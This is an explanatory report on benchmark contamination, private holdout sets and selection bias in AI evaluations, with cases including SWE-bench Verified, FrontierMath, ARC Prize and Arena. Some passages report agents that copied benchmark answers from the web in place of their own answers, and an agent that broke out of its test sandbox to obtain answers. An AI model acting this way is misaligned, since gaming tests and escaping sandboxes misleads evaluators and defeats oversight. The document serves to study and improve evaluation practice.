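None of this shows how the rules reached the model. K3.1 Pro also scores 16 points lower on MaxxBench, which alters familiar coding tasks, but such a drop can occur even if no test items leaked.

### Freshly written twins

An examiner can also write new items that match the public ones in style and difficulty, then compare the two scores. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to match those in GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. At a score of 80%, the standard error of the gap between sets of this size is about 1.6 points, so chance cannot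 explain a gap of 8.

A twin test set gives a false positive for contamination if its items are harder than the originals, as happened with the rebuilt ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues took care to match the difficulty, but no one can match it perfectly.

Later work has shown that false negatives, where a holdout test misses contamination, are a serious problem too. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, and its score rose by about 20 points on that half and about as much on the other half. The training would probably also have raised its score on a twin written in the style of MuSR, so the public and twin scores would have been close despite the contamination. A small gap between the two scores therefore rules out simple recall of the public items, but not practice on items like them.

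A clean result also doesn't apply to later models. The leading models of 2024 showed little sign of memorising GSM8K, but two years later ERNIE could recite four-fifths of it.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark, partly because of contamination. Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks is to repair a fault that users reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and a model passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having software engineers screen 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, and developers then quoted their scores on it when they released new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning it.

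The first is faulty grading. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details of the code that a correct repair did not need.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

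The auditors chose tasks that a model had struggled with, so these rates do not apply to the remaining 362. But the 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the benchmark, which means a system that works only from the instructions should rarely score much above 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%.

The second reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the project in question, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes, even if it had never trained on the benchmark.

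OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 rounds. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints and reviewed the published examples by hand.

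This is good evidence that all three models had trained on some of the material. OpenAI also says that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflects exposure to it, but the company did not publish the number of contaminated tasks or an estimate of the effect on scores. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" (Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*).

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Models questioned in the same way had shown milder contamination on it, and none could reproduce a complete repair. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation because of the grading faults described in the last section.

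### How many copies it takes

To measure how contamination affects scores, researchers have to add test items to the training data deliberately. Rylan Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, using the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. (Joachim Schaeffer, who studied Kimi, is a different researcher.) They trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set.

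With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about the same as clean models, which could solve almost none of the problems. At about 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum. The scores fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, which showed that the models had only memorised the originals.

The memorised solutions were also easily disrupted. Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. A single wrong word can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution, and a long solution gives it more chances to choose one. Contamination may therefore inflate scores more on tests with short answers.

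The figure of 100 copies does not carry over directly to commercial models. One hundred copies of the MATH test set contain about 140 million tokens (word fragments), roughly 2% of the training data for the largest model that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.0014%. However, among the models tested, larger ones gained more from the same number of copies, and even the largest had only 344 million parameters.

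There is also evidence that long training can weaken the effect of a few exposures to a test item, so a few copies early in a long training run probably add little to a score. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models for up to 16 times as long on fresh text, the clean models got better at predicting the test solutions, while the heavily contaminated ones got worse. They cite Bordt and colleagues (2025), who found that extra training also weakened the effect on multiple-choice tests, using models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. In the spiking study, detectors could barely identify items that an 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 500 billion tokens, had seen once.

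Copies that arrive late in training are more of a concern because the model reads little afterward that could dilute them. The ZebraLogic puzzles, for example, were in one of Olmo 3's last training stages. The effect of many repeated copies may also last through a modern training run. ERNIE could still recite most of HumanEval at the end of its training, though nobody outside Baidu knows how many copies it read.

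### Gains from paraphrases and late training

Spiesberger and colleagues studied late exposure by training Olmo 3 further on test items, or on reworded versions of them, with worked answers from a stronger model. They trained on half of each benchmark and held out the other half to see whether any gain carried over.

The results varied widely between benchmarks. On MuSR, training on either exact copies or reworded items from half the benchmark raised scores by about 20 points on both that half and the other. On MBPP, exact copies added 17 points on the half used in training and 2 on the other half, while reworded versions added 9 and 7. ZebraLogic scores rose substantially after training on exact copies but hardly at all with reworded puzzles. The largest gain in the controlled experiments was 22 points.

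Two comparisons count against the possibility that the worked answers made Olmo 3 a better reasoner in general. Training on passages that only resembled MuSR items barely raised its MuSR score, and MuSR training did not help on TrueDetective, a similar benchmark. The one clear exception was MBPP, where training on reworded items also improved performance on HumanEval.

These gains come from concentrated training, so the 22-point figure does not estimate the inflation in Olmo 3's published scores. Olmo 3's training data contained no duplicates of MuSR. In a second set of experiments, the researchers mixed duplicates into other training data in more realistic amounts. For these experiments, the paper's abstract gives a gain of 13 to 19 points on held-out items, and its introduction gives 10 to 11 points for MuSR.

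Singh removed ability from the comparison by using questions whose answers a model cannot deduce. LeakScale has 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four plausible values, and a private list determines which value is correct. A model that has not seen the list can only guess, so it scores 25% on average. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two small add-ons, one on the answers to half the tasks in that language and the other on the answers to the rest. Each task was scored with an add-on that had seen its answer and with one that had not, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

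Exposure to the answers raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points across two models and two programming languages. The gains were almost the same when Singh paraphrased the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) and smaller when the tasks had a different structure (2.8 to 5.6 points).

The size of the score increases depends heavily on the set-up. Each answer appeared 64 times in training, but Singh ran the add-ons at well under half strength. The results are therefore better evidence that exposure can raise scores than of how much it raises them in commercial models.

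The gains in LeakScale persisted after rewording, while those in the MATH experiment disappeared, probably because of what the models had to remember. A small model can only recite a long MATH solution, but in LeakScale it needs one short fact, which is just as useful when the task is reworded. Rewording a test is therefore better at detecting recited solutions than leaked answers, which it detects poorly.

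### Correcting a contaminated score

Wei and colleagues propose that developers "spike" their training data by adding a few test items on purpose and recording how many times each appears. Developers can then see how a detector responds to items they know are contaminated, and use this to estimate the chance that the model has memorised any other item. About ten spiked items were enough to calibrate a simple detector, and a detector calibrated on one dataset often worked on others.

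Correcting a score requires knowing which items leaked and how many of them the model would have solved without the leak. Suppose that 30% of a test leaked and that the leaked items were the hard ones. Without the leak, the model would have solved 20% of those and 77% of the rest, for a score of 60%. If it memorised all the leaked answers, it scores 84%. Dropping the leaked items gives 77%, which is much too high because only the easier items remain. Marking the leaked items wrong gives 54%, which is too low because the model would have solved some of them.

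A better correction also estimates whether the model would have solved each leaked item. If $c_i$ is the chance that the model memorised item $i$, $q_i$ the chance that it would have passed without the leak, and $y_i$ its actual result (1 or 0), the corrected score is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[c_i\,q_i + (1-c_i)\,y_i\big].$$

In the example, each leaked item would count for 0.2, which restores the true score of 60%. Wei and colleagues tested several corrections on a pair of models that differed only in whether test items had been added to the training data, so they could check the corrected scores against the clean model's score. The combined formula did best in many of the conditions they simulated. Its weakness is that estimating $q_i$ takes far more data than estimating $c_i$.

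The same idea gives a rough correction for ERNIE. HumanEval, OpenBookQA, GSM8K and GPQA-Main account for about 85% of the fall in its average. Suppose an ERNIE that had not seen the leaked items would have passed them at the same rate as DeepSeek and Hy3, the two least contaminated models, pass those benchmarks as a whole. The four benchmarks would then lower its average by about 2 points, compared with 14 when the leaked items count as wrong. ERNIE would keep its lead over the other three models, though leaks that the strict rule missed could still account for some of that lead.

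Spiking needs the developer's cooperation, and it doesn't correct for any improvement that training on some test items brings on the others. Wei and colleagues treat that improvement as real ability, while Spiesberger and colleagues treat it as inflation. Which view is right depends on the claim being made. A model that has learned to solve MuSR stories should also do well on new ones, but its failure to improve on TrueDetective is a reason to doubt any broader claim about reasoning.

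## Keeping a holdout set private, and what privacy costs

Contamination is hard to detect and harder to correct for, so examiners try to keep test items out of the training data in the first place. They have to control who sees each item from the day someone writes it until the day they stop using it. This control, or custody, comes down to six decisions:

1. Who writes the items. Writers know the questions and the answers, so they should agree not to share or reuse them, and they should keep drafts out of commercial chatbots. Screening questions on leading models, as the makers of Humanity's Last Exam did, can also expose them before the test exists.
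2. Who stores them. A few named people should hold the items, with the answers in a separate file that only the grader reads.
3. Who runs the system. If the developer runs the test and reports the score, the developer has the items. The examiner or a neutral body should run it.
4. What the developer learns. A total score gives away little, while a list of passed and failed items helps the developer work out the answers.
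5. What the examiner records. The log should give the exact version and settings of the system, every run (including abandoned ones), every output, and everyone who opened the items.
6. When to retire the items. The examiner should fix the rule in advance, for example after a set date, a set number of runs or any known leak.

Even total scores leak information if there are enough of them. ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks made of puzzles where the solver must work out an unstated rule. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the first version used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions between 2020 and 2024, and contestants received about 10,000 scores on them.

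### Why testing a closed model exposes the items

A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or approves, so testing it means sending every question to those servers, and the questions may enter later training data. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American college entrance test, which students remember little of afterwards. They conclude that AI tests need stricter secrecy than tests for people.

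The usual protection is a zero-retention agreement, in which the company promises to delete the questions and responses once the model has answered. This gives the examiner a legal claim if the company breaks its promise, and obliges the company to set up its systems so that nobody trains on the questions by accident. But the examiner usually can't inspect the servers to check. The agreement also doesn't bind anyone else who receives the questions, such as the operator of a search engine the model uses.

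The company can also change its terms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and outputs for at least 30 days to look for misuse, and it stopped offering zero retention for that model (Anthropic's *Covered Models*). Although keeping prompts is not the same as training on them, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, and that some other evaluators withheld their private questions. Epoch AI, however, published scores for Fable 5 that week on its mostly private benchmark, FrontierMath. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a system that it says gives customers the same privacy as zero retention, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

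Another problem with closed models, seen in the Fable 5 tests, is that the examiner may not know which model answered. Anthropic's safety filters refused some questions, and in some set-ups an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. This happened on about 8% of the tasks in one index. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, Fable 5 scored 93% when the older model could answer the refused questions and 56% when refusals counted as failures. An examiner who didn't log the switches could not have explained the difference.

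If the developer has released the model's weights, the examiner can avoid the exposure by running the model on private machines. Renting another company's machines gives weaker protection. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI ran a DeepSeek model through Fireworks, an American host, for data security. The service failed so often that Epoch AI tested only a random 100 of about 300 problems, which raised the standard error by about 70%.

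A developer can also hand over the whole system to the tester. NIST has long tested face recognition this way, running companies' algorithms on images that the companies never see. This works well for a small program, but a company whose main asset is the weights of a large language model may be reluctant to hand them over.

### Leakage while the test is running

An agent with web access can look up answers during the test, even if none were in its training data. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured how often this happened with three Perplexity search agents. They ran the agents on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and recorded every page the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if those pages included a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

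The rate was about 3.4% for all three agents on Humanity's Last Exam, between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA, and about 1% on SimpleQA. In some logs, the agent worked out one answer, found a different one in the dataset and submitted that instead.

The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the total score on Humanity's Last Exam, because it affected so few questions.

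That probably underestimates the total leakage, since the check only recognised copies on one site with the benchmark's name in the address. One agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam fell noticeably when the researchers limited the search to pages from before the benchmark's release. Some of the later pages may have contained answers, though others may just have been useful.

The rate also depends on the agent and the test. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never opened a Hugging Face page in this study. But Claude Opus 4.8 often found published fixes on SWE-bench Pro, so the 3% figure is a poor guide to the rate for a current agent on a coding test.

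The usual safeguards did little to stop the copying. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA require users to request access, but people with access uploaded open copies, and some removed the canary strings. Han and colleagues recommend using several filters at once, searching the retrieved pages for the text of the questions, and publishing the filters along with the score.

An agent with web access can also leak a private question by searching for its wording, which sends that wording to the search engine. ARC Prize keeps web search off for this reason.

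Turning off search does not always stop an agent from getting the test answers. In 2026, some agents obtained benchmark answers from outside their test environment, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). The security firm that described one of these cases advises testers to block network access by default, allow only the connections the test needs, and check what the agent did as well as its final answer.

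### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, commissioned from mathematicians and announced in November 2024. OpenAI paid for it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it gets only the problems. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

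Many of the mathematicians did not know that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3, which had a record score on the benchmark. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open. In the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's associate director wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

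Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. But OpenAI ran the o3 test itself, on problems it had the solutions to, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's report of the score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the score but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set (The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*).

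The economist Paul Romer objected that even this would not settle the matter. He wanted o3 tested on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen, but OpenAI was going to see the text of all 50 (Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*). He has a point, because a company with the problems could pay mathematicians to solve them, or write similar ones for practice. Withholding the solutions makes cheating slower and more expensive, but a set that the developer can read isn't a holdout set in the strict sense.

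The holdout set is also small, with 50 problems compared with 250 in the rest of the benchmark. If a model solves half of the problems, the standard error of the difference between its scores on the two sets is 7.7 points, so the comparison would reliably reveal only inflation well above 15 points. An update to the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* noted that results for the holdout set did not seem to be public.

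### ARC Prize and Scale AI

ARC Prize divides its hidden tasks into two sets because a set used to test closed models can't stay completely secret. In ARC-AGI-2, each set has 120 tasks (*ARC Prize 2025* (2026)).

Scores on the *private set* decide who wins the prize competition. Contestants submit programs that run without internet access, so no data can leave the machine. This rules out models such as GPT and Claude, which run on their developers' servers. In 2025, ARC Prize also began requiring contestants to share their solutions before seeing their final scores.

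ARC Prize uses the *semi-private set* to test commercial models. It requires zero-retention agreements but accepts that some tasks may leak over time, which is why it calls the set semi-private. It releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It runs each test once and tells developers not to expect repeated tests while they improve a model.

ARC Prize also tracks the gap between scores on the public tasks and the semi-private ones. A narrowing gap is a reasonable sign that the semi-private tasks may have leaked, but the gap also narrows when models become good enough to pass nearly all the tasks in both sets.

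ARC Prize accepts a new score from an outside submission only if the public and semi-private results agree, which on ARC-AGI-2 means within 3 points of each other. The semi-private set's 120 tasks are too few to support that limit for a mid-range score. A system that would pass half of all such tasks has a standard error of 4.6 points on that set, so its two results would differ by more than 3 points about half the time without any cheating, unless matching the two sets has removed much of the chance error.

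Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and also runs the SEAL leaderboards, which rank models on test sets that it keeps unpublished. Experts in each field write and review the items. Truong and colleagues report that Scale AI blocks models that may already have seen the prompts through an earlier test. The rule is sensible because a developer may have trained its second model on questions sent to its first. But it also means that a test set can become unusable after one round for the companies whose models people most want to compare.

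| Hidden set | Who can see the items | Can it test closed models? | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for a subset | Yes | 12 sample problems and the testing code |
| ARC-AGI semi-private | ARC Prize, and model providers during a test | Yes | Public tasks, testing code and policy |
| ARC-AGI private | A few trusted parties | No | Public tasks and the winners' code |
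| SEAL | Scale AI | Yes | A description of the method |

### What outsiders lose

The most serious objection to private sets is that outsiders can't find the mistakes in them. FrontierMath is the clearest example. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The new version, released in June, corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). Developers had been quoting scores on the benchmark throughout the roughly 19 months since its announcement.

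Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected version, while the ranking of models stayed similar. With ImageNet, too, rankings changed less than scores. Anyone who had used the old scores to judge how much mathematics AI could do would have underestimated it.

Publishing the problems might have helped people find the errors sooner, but it wouldn't have guaranteed that. SWE-bench Verified was public from 2024, but OpenAI didn't publish its audit of the faulty tasks until 2026.

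Outsiders can't repeat the test either. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that everyone who reads a private score has to trust the model's provider and every researcher who handles the items. One careless person can leak the set, and outsiders may never find out.

Curators are harder to trust when they have a financial interest. Scale AI may sell a developer training data that resembles the tasks in its own SEAL leaderboards, because the company produces both, sometimes with the same kinds of experts. The developer's model would then have an advantage on SEAL even if no test item leaked. OpenAI has solutions to FrontierMath problems that its competitors can't see. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4, though Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found.

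ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies too. It discloses them, gives donors no access to the hidden tasks, and requires staff with a stake in a company to withdraw from decisions about that company's models. It publishes a new model's results within 30 days of release, so a donor can't keep a bad score from coming out. These rules make it much easier for outsiders to notice if the conflict of interest affects the results, though they don't remove it.

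Private sets also tend to be small, because every item costs money and will eventually need replacing. The hardest part of FrontierMath now has 43 problems, two of them public. Fable 5 scored 88% on it, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public, including what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. For example, the College Board keeps SAT questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. NIST similarly keeps the images in its face recognition tests secret and publishes detailed reports.

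This would help buyers judge whether a test is relevant to them, but it would not have exposed the errors in FrontierMath, which were in the individual problems. Truong and colleagues also say the rule for marking answers should stay secret, which seems a mistake for automatic graders. Outsiders found many of the faults described earlier, such as a grader that passes empty replies, only because they could read the grader's code. An examiner can often publish that code without publishing any test items.

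### Whether private benchmarks stay useful for longer

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks to find out why some saturate, meaning they stop distinguishing between the best models. Private benchmarks had saturated about as much as public ones, and the researchers advise against relying on secrecy alone as a long-term defence.

Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is very weak evidence that secrecy makes no difference. If two of the four had saturated, the 95% interval for the true saturation rate among private benchmarks would run from 7% to 93%.

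Their measure of saturation also needs care. For each benchmark, they took the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$ and calculated

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2},$$

where $\text{SE}_\Delta$ is the standard error of the difference. If the top five models have nearly the same score, $R$ is close to 0 and $S$ is close to 1. They found that 29 benchmarks had an $S$ of at least 0.7, which means that the top five were within about 0.6 standard errors of each other.

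However, they calculated the standard error as if a test with $n$ items had only $\sqrt{n}$, to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. A test with 1,000 items therefore counts as having about 32. At scores near 90%, such a test could count as saturated even if the top five models were spread over 4.5 points, which on 1,000 items is normally clear evidence that one model is better. The study sorts benchmarks into five categories, and only 18% of them stayed in the same category with the ordinary formula. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, so the study is more reliable on which benchmarks are most saturated than on how many are saturated.

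In the study, older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. The link with size comes partly from the formula, since a smaller test has a larger standard error and so a higher $S$. The trend with age alone was not statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a model that included all the factors.

Even a much larger sample of private benchmarks would not show whether their scores are more accurate, because saturation does not measure accuracy. If five models can all do tax work almost perfectly, a private tax test will be saturated even though its scores are accurate. A leak into one model's training data can also spread the scores out, as ERNIE's did on GPQA, and make a test look less saturated. Examiners keep test sets private to prevent errors caused by leaks, but Akhtar and colleagues did not test whether this works.

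### Partial release, rotation and outside audit

One compromise is to publish part of the benchmark. Google's FACTS Grounding, which tests whether models stick to a source document, makes half of its items public. Researchers can study those items for errors and shortcuts, and compare a model's scores on the two halves to look for contamination. The two halves should be split at random from one pool (see the section on design). FrontierMath's 12 public problems show the style of the test but are too few for finding its flaws or detecting contamination.

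Rotation, or replacing the hidden items on a schedule, limits how long a leak can inflate scores. It also lets the examiner publish retired items so that outsiders can check past scores. However, scores from different sets may not be comparable. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, along with the cost of writing new items. Running a few older models on each new set helps with comparison, because any change in a frozen model's score must come from the items or from chance.

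An outside auditor can check a private set without publishing it. FrontierMath had faults in 42% of its problems, so a random sample of ten would have included at least one faulty problem more than 99% of the time. The auditor would still have needed to recognise the fault, which could take a specialist hours per problem, but that is a short time compared with 19 months of wrong scores. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics who review its methods but don't check every result, so their approval is only weak evidence that any particular score is right.

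Audits work best when the auditor chooses the sample and can publish the findings without the curator's permission. The auditor should also see the access log, since the test items can have correct answers even if they have leaked.

### Formats that resist contamination

Some benchmarks don't need to hide an answer key because nobody knows the answers yet. FrontierMath's newer Open Problems collection consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and a computer can check any proposed solution (Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*). But this only works for problems whose solutions are easy to check, and a problem loses its value as a test once someone publishes a solution. Such problems are also far too hard to measure how well a model does ordinary work.

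Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a more general format for publishing benchmark questions that a model can answer but not train on. A language model converts the words of a question into internal numbers and uses those to write its response, but ordinary training needs the words themselves. The benchmark's makers would therefore run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and publish the numbers instead of the text, along with the correct answer. To test a different model, the examiner would first translate the numbers into that model's internal format.

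The format would have to meet three requirements. Nobody should be able to recover the text with reasonable effort, a model should respond to the numbers much as it would to the text, and the translation should work for other models.

The first requirement looks the hardest to meet. A model that can answer a question from the stored numbers may also be able to repeat the question if asked. In a standard language model, the numbers stored at the first layer depend only on each word fragment and its position, so anyone with the anchor model could match them back to the fragments one by one. The makers would need a way to disguise those numbers while keeping them usable by the model under test.

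A second difficulty is that a model might fail a question only because it was poorly translated. The developer of a closed model would also have to run the test itself or give the examiner access to the model's internals. Since people couldn't read the published questions, outsiders would have about as much trouble finding errors in the answer key as they do with a private set.

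## Claims that rest on the best of many results

A perfectly guarded holdout set can still give an inflated score if developers run many versions of a system on it and publish only the best result. Luck usually raises the best score, and the typical size of the increase can be calculated.

Imagine 20 versions of a system, each of which would pass exactly half of all possible items. An examiner tests them on 1,000 items, so each score has a standard error of 1.6 points. A typical version scores about 50%, but the best of the 20 scores about 53% on average, although it is no better than the rest. If $N$ equally good versions have independent errors, the highest score is expected to be too high by

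$$\text{bias} = e_N\,\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard error of one score and $e_N$ is the average value of the largest of $N$ draws from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. For 1,000 items and a true pass rate of 50%:

| Versions tried | $e_N$ | Bias if errors are independent | Bias if errors have correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
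| 20 | 1.87 | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.1 points | 2.6 points |

The usual 95% interval does not correct for picking the highest score. With 20 independent versions, the interval around that score lies entirely above the true value about 40% of the time. With 100 versions, this happens 92% of the time.

The bias grows slowly with the number of versions. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 1.1 points, so a reader needs only a rough count to discount a claim that rests on the best of many results. Without any count, the right discount could be anything from zero to 5 points.

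The last column of the table is usually more realistic, because developers test all their versions on the same items. If the items are easy, every version's score goes up, which doesn't affect which version scores highest. Only the part of the error that versions don't share creates the bias, which becomes $e_N\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$ if the errors have correlation $\rho$. A correlation of 0.75 halves the bias. In the example, that correlation means that any two versions disagree on 12.5% of the items, compared with 50% if their results were unrelated. Developers can measure this disagreement from their item-by-item results.

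Real versions also differ in ability. Suppose their true pass rates have a standard deviation of $\tau$, and $\sigma$ is now the unshared error only. The winner's score is expected to exceed the average score by $e_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$. A share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 1.6 points, the best of 20 versions scores about 4.2 points above the average, and half of this is real. Testing many versions is therefore a sensible way to find a good one, but the winner's score is a poor estimate of its ability.

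### Choosing on one set and scoring on another

The remedy is to use separate items for the choice and for the published score:

1. List the versions that will compete and write down the rule for choosing between them.
2. Score every version on the validation set and pick the winner.
3. Freeze the winner, including its instructions, settings, tools and number of attempts per item.
4. Score it once on the holdout set and publish that score, whatever it is.
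5. Report how many versions competed and how they scored on the validation set.

In the example, the winner of 20 would score about 53% on the validation set and about 50% on the holdout set. A fall of this size is the normal result of choosing the best, so it isn't evidence of contamination. Developers who adjust the system after seeing the holdout score need a new holdout set for the next claim.

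The count in step 5 should include every training run, prompt, random seed, grader, test subset and benchmark whose result the developers might have published instead, as well as runs they abandoned because the early results looked poor. A company that runs 30 benchmarks and advertises its best eight results has made a best-of-many claim, even if it built only one model.

A claim that one system beat its rivals requires scores for more than one system on the holdout set. If an examiner tests twelve systems and then rescores only the winner on fresh items, the new score is unbiased, but there are no rival scores on those items to compare it with. Rescoring the top three or four systems on the same fresh items shows whether the winner still leads.

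If no fresh items are left, a reader can roughly correct the score by subtracting the bias that the formula gives. This correction is cautious because it assumes the versions were equally good, so that the winner led only by luck. For the Cambridge student who reported 77% after eight experiments on 100 items, luck could account for about 6 or 7 points if the errors were independent.

### Systems that pick from their own answers

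Some systems write many answers to each question and submit one of them. A coding agent might write 20 programs, run them against the customer's own tests, and submit the one that passes the most. The selection rule is then part of the system. The score is fair if the rule uses only information the system would have in ordinary use and the examiner marks only the submitted answer.

A score for the best of several attempts is misleading if the answer key is used to pick the best one. A system that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 97% of the time. A developer may publish the 97%, but customers get that success rate only if they or the system can recognise a correct answer among the ten. If the system chooses by majority vote or with its own checker, the examiner has to measure how well that works, and should also report the number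 of attempts, because ten attempts cost about ten times as much as one.

A developer that runs a whole benchmark ten times should publish the average score rather than the best one, because customers can't choose a lucky run in advance.

### Meta's 27 variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people type a request, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores. A model that leads another by $d$ points is expected to win a share $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of the votes between them, which is 57% for a 50-point lead and 64% for a 100-point lead.

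The operators let companies test unreleased models on the site under made-up names and learn the scores privately. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that this allowed a few companies to test many variants and publish only the best. They collected 5,864 pairings between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. On the main leaderboard, they traced 27 variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. Models' answers about who trained them aren't fully reliable, and some of the operators' own test models said they were ChatGPT. But the operators, then called LMArena, did not dispute the count in their public reply. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

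The Llama 4 entry on the leaderboard also broke the rule about freezing the winner. The leaderboard's operators wrote that Meta should have made clear that the entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the downloadable version.

Singh and colleagues simulated how much a company could gain by choosing among variants. Their summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note on the simulation, adds that finding a variant that really is better should not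 count as bias, because benchmarks are partly meant to help people choose the best model.

The formula for versions of unequal ability separates the winner's real advantage from its luck. An appendix example in *The Leaderboard Illusion* has 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, which gives a standard error of 6.3 points, and true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points. Singh and colleagues put the bias at about 56 points. By the formula, the winner would score about 47 points above the average variant. About 43 of those points would come from a real advantage with Arena's voters and about 4 from luck. Arena's operators are therefore right that most of the simulated gain is real. But a rival that submits a single variant misses out on all 47 points, so unequal access to private testing can still distort a ranking of companies.

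If the variants are identical, the whole gain is luck. The paper's appendix puts this gain at 18 points for the best of 50 identical variants, but it uses an approximation that is too high for so few variants. The exact value of $e_N$ gives 14 points, fairly close to the operators' figure of 11. Luck would add more in shorter tests. With 1,000 votes per variant, the best of 27 identical models would gain about 22 points.

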